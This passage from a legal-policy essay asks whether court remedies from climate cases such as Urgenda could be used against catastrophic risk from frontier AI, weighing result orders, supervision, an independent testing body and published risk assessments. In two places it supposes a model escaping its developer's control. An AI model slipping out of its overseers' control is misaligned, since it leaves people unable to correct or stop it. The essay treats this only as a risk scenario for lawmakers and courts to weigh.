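A result order for AI lacks an agreed number that covers the danger as a whole. A court could still order a narrower result if it concerned the state's own defences. Japan's plan commits the government to looking for weaknesses in its critical systems with the help of highly capable frontier models, and a court could turn a commitment of that kind into a dated outcome:

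> By 31 December 2028 the state must ensure that a frontier model has tested every critical government network for weaknesses, and that the operators have repaired the serious ones.

The order binds only the state, so it avoids the complaint that judges are writing rules for companies that were not in court. Officials can count networks, tests and repairs. The natural target is 100 per cent of networks, since an attacker needs only one that is open. The state can choose its own testers and methods.

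The list of networks could come from the plan in version A and from the statute in version B. In version C, judges would have to decide which networks are critical, unless the government had already published a list. Even full compliance would protect people only against cyberattacks on the state, not against biological weapons or a developer losing control of a model. A network that passed in January might also fail against a newer model in June.

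Supervision can accompany any of these orders, as long as the court has the power to keep the case open:

> The government must report to the court every six months on the steps it has taken, and attach its testing body's latest findings. It must pay the claimants €50,000 for every week a report is late.

Dutch and Belgian judges could attach such a penalty. British judges usually rely on a clause that lets the parties return to court. They can also find a minister in contempt, as the House of Lords did in 1993 after the Home Office sent an asylum seeker abroad in breach of an order. The weekly sum is small, and a government half a year late would owe €1.3 million. But lateness is easy to prove.

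The weakness of the penalty is that it only punishes lateness. A government could meet the deadline with a long report that has no substance, and a judge without technical staff might struggle to notice. A commission like the one the Lahore High Court appointed could review the reports for the judge, but it would need members who had worked on model testing, and many such people have worked for the developers.

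### Two more orders: a testing body and published reasons

Two further orders ask the state for knowledge instead of a level of safety. One would create an independent body to evaluate models:

> Within a year the state must ensure that a public body, independent of developers and of the ministry that promotes the AI industry, can test frontier models on sale in the country and publish its findings.

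The European Court of Human Rights came close to an order like this in *Cannavacciuolo*, when it required independent monitoring. In version A or B, a court could also link the body to the plan or to the developers' duties.

Many governments would say they had already complied, so the details of the order matter. South Korea set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, before parliament had passed the law that provides for one (Stimson Center, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*). The institute operates under the science ministry, which also has to promote the industry, according to *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) by ITIF, an American think tank that favours light regulation. The British institute is likewise part of the department responsible for technology and innovation.

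Access matters even more than independence. If developers may refuse to hand over a model, the body can test only what they choose to show it, and making access compulsory would take a law in most countries. The court could avoid prescribing a law by ordering the government to secure access and letting it choose between agreement and legislation. But if the companies refused to agree, only legislation would remain, and the state could object, as the Dutch government did in *Urgenda*, that the court was in effect ordering it to legislate.

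The body could also test models thoroughly without its findings changing policy. To address this problem, Japan's plan calls for a mechanism that connects evaluation results to the rules and the work of ministries. A court could create the same link by requiring a minister to respond publicly to each serious finding within a month.

The other order concerns what the government tells the public:

> Within six months the government must publish its assessment of catastrophic risks from frontier AI, the evidence behind it, the measures it considered, and its reasons for rejecting any of them. It must update the assessment every year.

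The European Court of Human Rights set a precedent for this in *Guerra v. Italy* (1998), where it found a violation of the right to private and family life because the authorities had not told residents near a fertiliser factory about the risks of an accident. A court could make the order in all three versions. In version A it would overlap with the plan. In versions B and C it would give claimants and members of parliament a document that no statute now requires.

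An order to publish a risk assessment would be useful because it would make the government put its reasoning in writing. Ministers who think catastrophic risk is negligible would have to explain why, and later evidence could prove them wrong. A claimant could then use the assessment in a second lawsuit, much as the State's abandoned target counted against it in *Urgenda*.

A government can easily feign compliance, though, by publishing a long report that calls the risk "complex and evolving" and rejects every measure as premature. It can also withhold the most important evidence, sometimes rightly, because a precise account of how a model can help someone build a bomb would itself be dangerous. Instead of a general assessment, the court could require the government to answer a short list of specific questions, such as which models officials have tested for help with biological weapons, when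 they tested them, and which findings led to action.

| Order | Version A: plan required | Version B: company duties with gaps | Version C: no statute | What counts as compliance | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Available | Available | Available, probably from Strasbourg | A framework that covers the listed points | The state relabels existing policy |
| Quashing | Available | Rarely, as there is no plan | Hardly ever | A new and specific plan | Detailed but ineffective measures |
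| Declaration of incompatibility | Only if the planning statute is at fault | Available, but difficult inside the EU | Unavailable | An amended statute by the deadline | A late or unused law |
| Result order | If the plan supplies a standard | If the statute supplies a standard | Only with an outside benchmark | The stated outcome by the date | The outcome covers a small part of the danger |
| Supervision | With another order | With another order | With another order | Punctual reports with evidence | Reports without substance |
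| Testing body | Available | Available | Available, but compulsory access needs a law | Independent tests and published findings | No access, or no response to findings |
| Published reasons | Available | Available | Available | An assessment that others can check | Vague or secret content |

### The argument for transfer

Someone who thinks the climate remedies can carry over to frontier AI might argue as follows.

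1. A court can identify a minimum of protection below which the state breaks the law.
2. The court can order the state to reach that minimum and leave the means open.
3. Somebody can check whether the state has done so.
4. States usually obey such orders, at least in part.
5. A court that has found a breach over frontier AI can therefore use the same remedies with a reasonable chance of success.

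The minimum in the first premise can be qualitative. Under *Öneryıldız*, a state falls below it by licensing and supervising nothing in a field it knows to be deadly. Judges could apply this standard to version C without settling how likely a catastrophe is. They would struggle to apply it to version B, where the state has rules and the dispute is over whether those rules are strict enough.

The second premise was easy to satisfy in climate cases, because a government can cut emissions in many ways. With AI, there is often only one way to achieve an outcome precise enough to check, as with an order that developers have every model tested. The premise holds better for an order to write a plan or explain a policy, because the government decides the content.

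The third premise is that compliance can be checked. In the climate cases, this relied on emissions inventories that every industrial country already published. Developers hold most of the information about their frontier models, and the government may know no more than the claimants do, so a court will probably need a testing body before it can verify anything about the models themselves. Orders about the state's own conduct do not have this problem, because anyone can see whether a plan exists or a report is late.

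The fourth premise has a mixed record even in climate law, as South Korea's late amendment and the Swiss response show. Governments may be more reluctant over AI, because they want the industry as well as protection from it. In its plan, Japan aims to become "the most AI-friendly country in the world" and treats AI as a matter of national strength. But governments usually obeyed climate orders that cost them little, and publishing evidence costs far less than closing a power station.

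The argument also has an unstated premise, that obeying the order would make people safer. The objection that development may move abroad applies to this premise. Suppose five companies in five countries offer models that help equally with an attack, and a court order leads one country to stop its company. An attacker could use one of the other four models, so the danger would hardly change. The Dutch reasoning that every tonne counts does not apply here, because it relies on each cut reducing the total, as closing one of five equal coal plants would cut their emissions by a fifth.

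Supporters of transfer can reply that a state can regulate models sold in its market, wherever they were developed, and that a company that moves its laboratory still wants customers. The AI Act applies to foreign developers that offer their models in the EU, and South Korea makes certain foreign companies appoint a local representative. This approach works for commercial services, but it fails against models that anyone can download and against attackers in other countries who use models that never entered the state's market.

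A better reply is that Article 2 protects people, and regulating developers is only one way of doing so. A state can repair weak networks, stock vaccines and make laboratories screen orders for dangerous DNA. These measures resemble adaptation in climate policy. They help wherever the model came from, so the relocation objection does not apply to them. They help much less against a model that escapes its developer's control altogether, so the objection still has some force in the gravest scenario.

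Another objection is that judges lack expertise. ITIF criticises the South Korean law for giving a central committee too much influence over regulation. It argues that, even with expert advisers, the committee cannot know as much about medical AI as a health ministry does, or as much about trading algorithms as a finance regulator does. If ITIF is right about a committee of ministers and specialists, the same criticism applies to three judges who heard a case for two days.

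The judges in the climate cases answered this objection by relying on an international scientific consensus, which AI mostly lacks. But the objection is stronger against some of the orders above than others. A court would need expertise to choose the ability at which a model becomes too dangerous, but hardly any to notice that a minister never replied to a warning. English judges decided the case about the 2021 climate strategy on roughly the second kind of question, without ruling on which policies would work.

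The last objection is that a court may fix a wrong rule in place. South Korea's compute threshold is a good test case because critics attacked it even before it applied. ITIF wants parliament to remove the threshold, arguing that computing power does not reliably predict risk, and would prefer that the safety institute test models already in use. It also warns that the Act locks in the bad parts along with the good by combining strategy, industry support and regulation in one statute. Ten days before the law took effect, Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argued that debate on amending the law should start at once.

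Parliament had already amended the law twice before it came into force, the second time by an act promulgated two days beforehand, according to the amendment history kept by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2026). The changes left the article on safety duties in place, but they show that a legislature can revise an AI statute within months when it wants to. A court order is harder to change, because a government that thinks a judge's threshold has become pointless must appeal or go back to court, and the order binds it in the meantime.

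The risk therefore depends mostly on what the judges write into the order. If they set a threshold themselves, a mistake may last for years. If they order parliament to set one, parliament can correct it but can also weaken it. A clause that lets either side ask the court to vary the order when the evidence changes would reduce the danger of a wrong rule, but it would also encourage a reluctant government to keep asking for changes.
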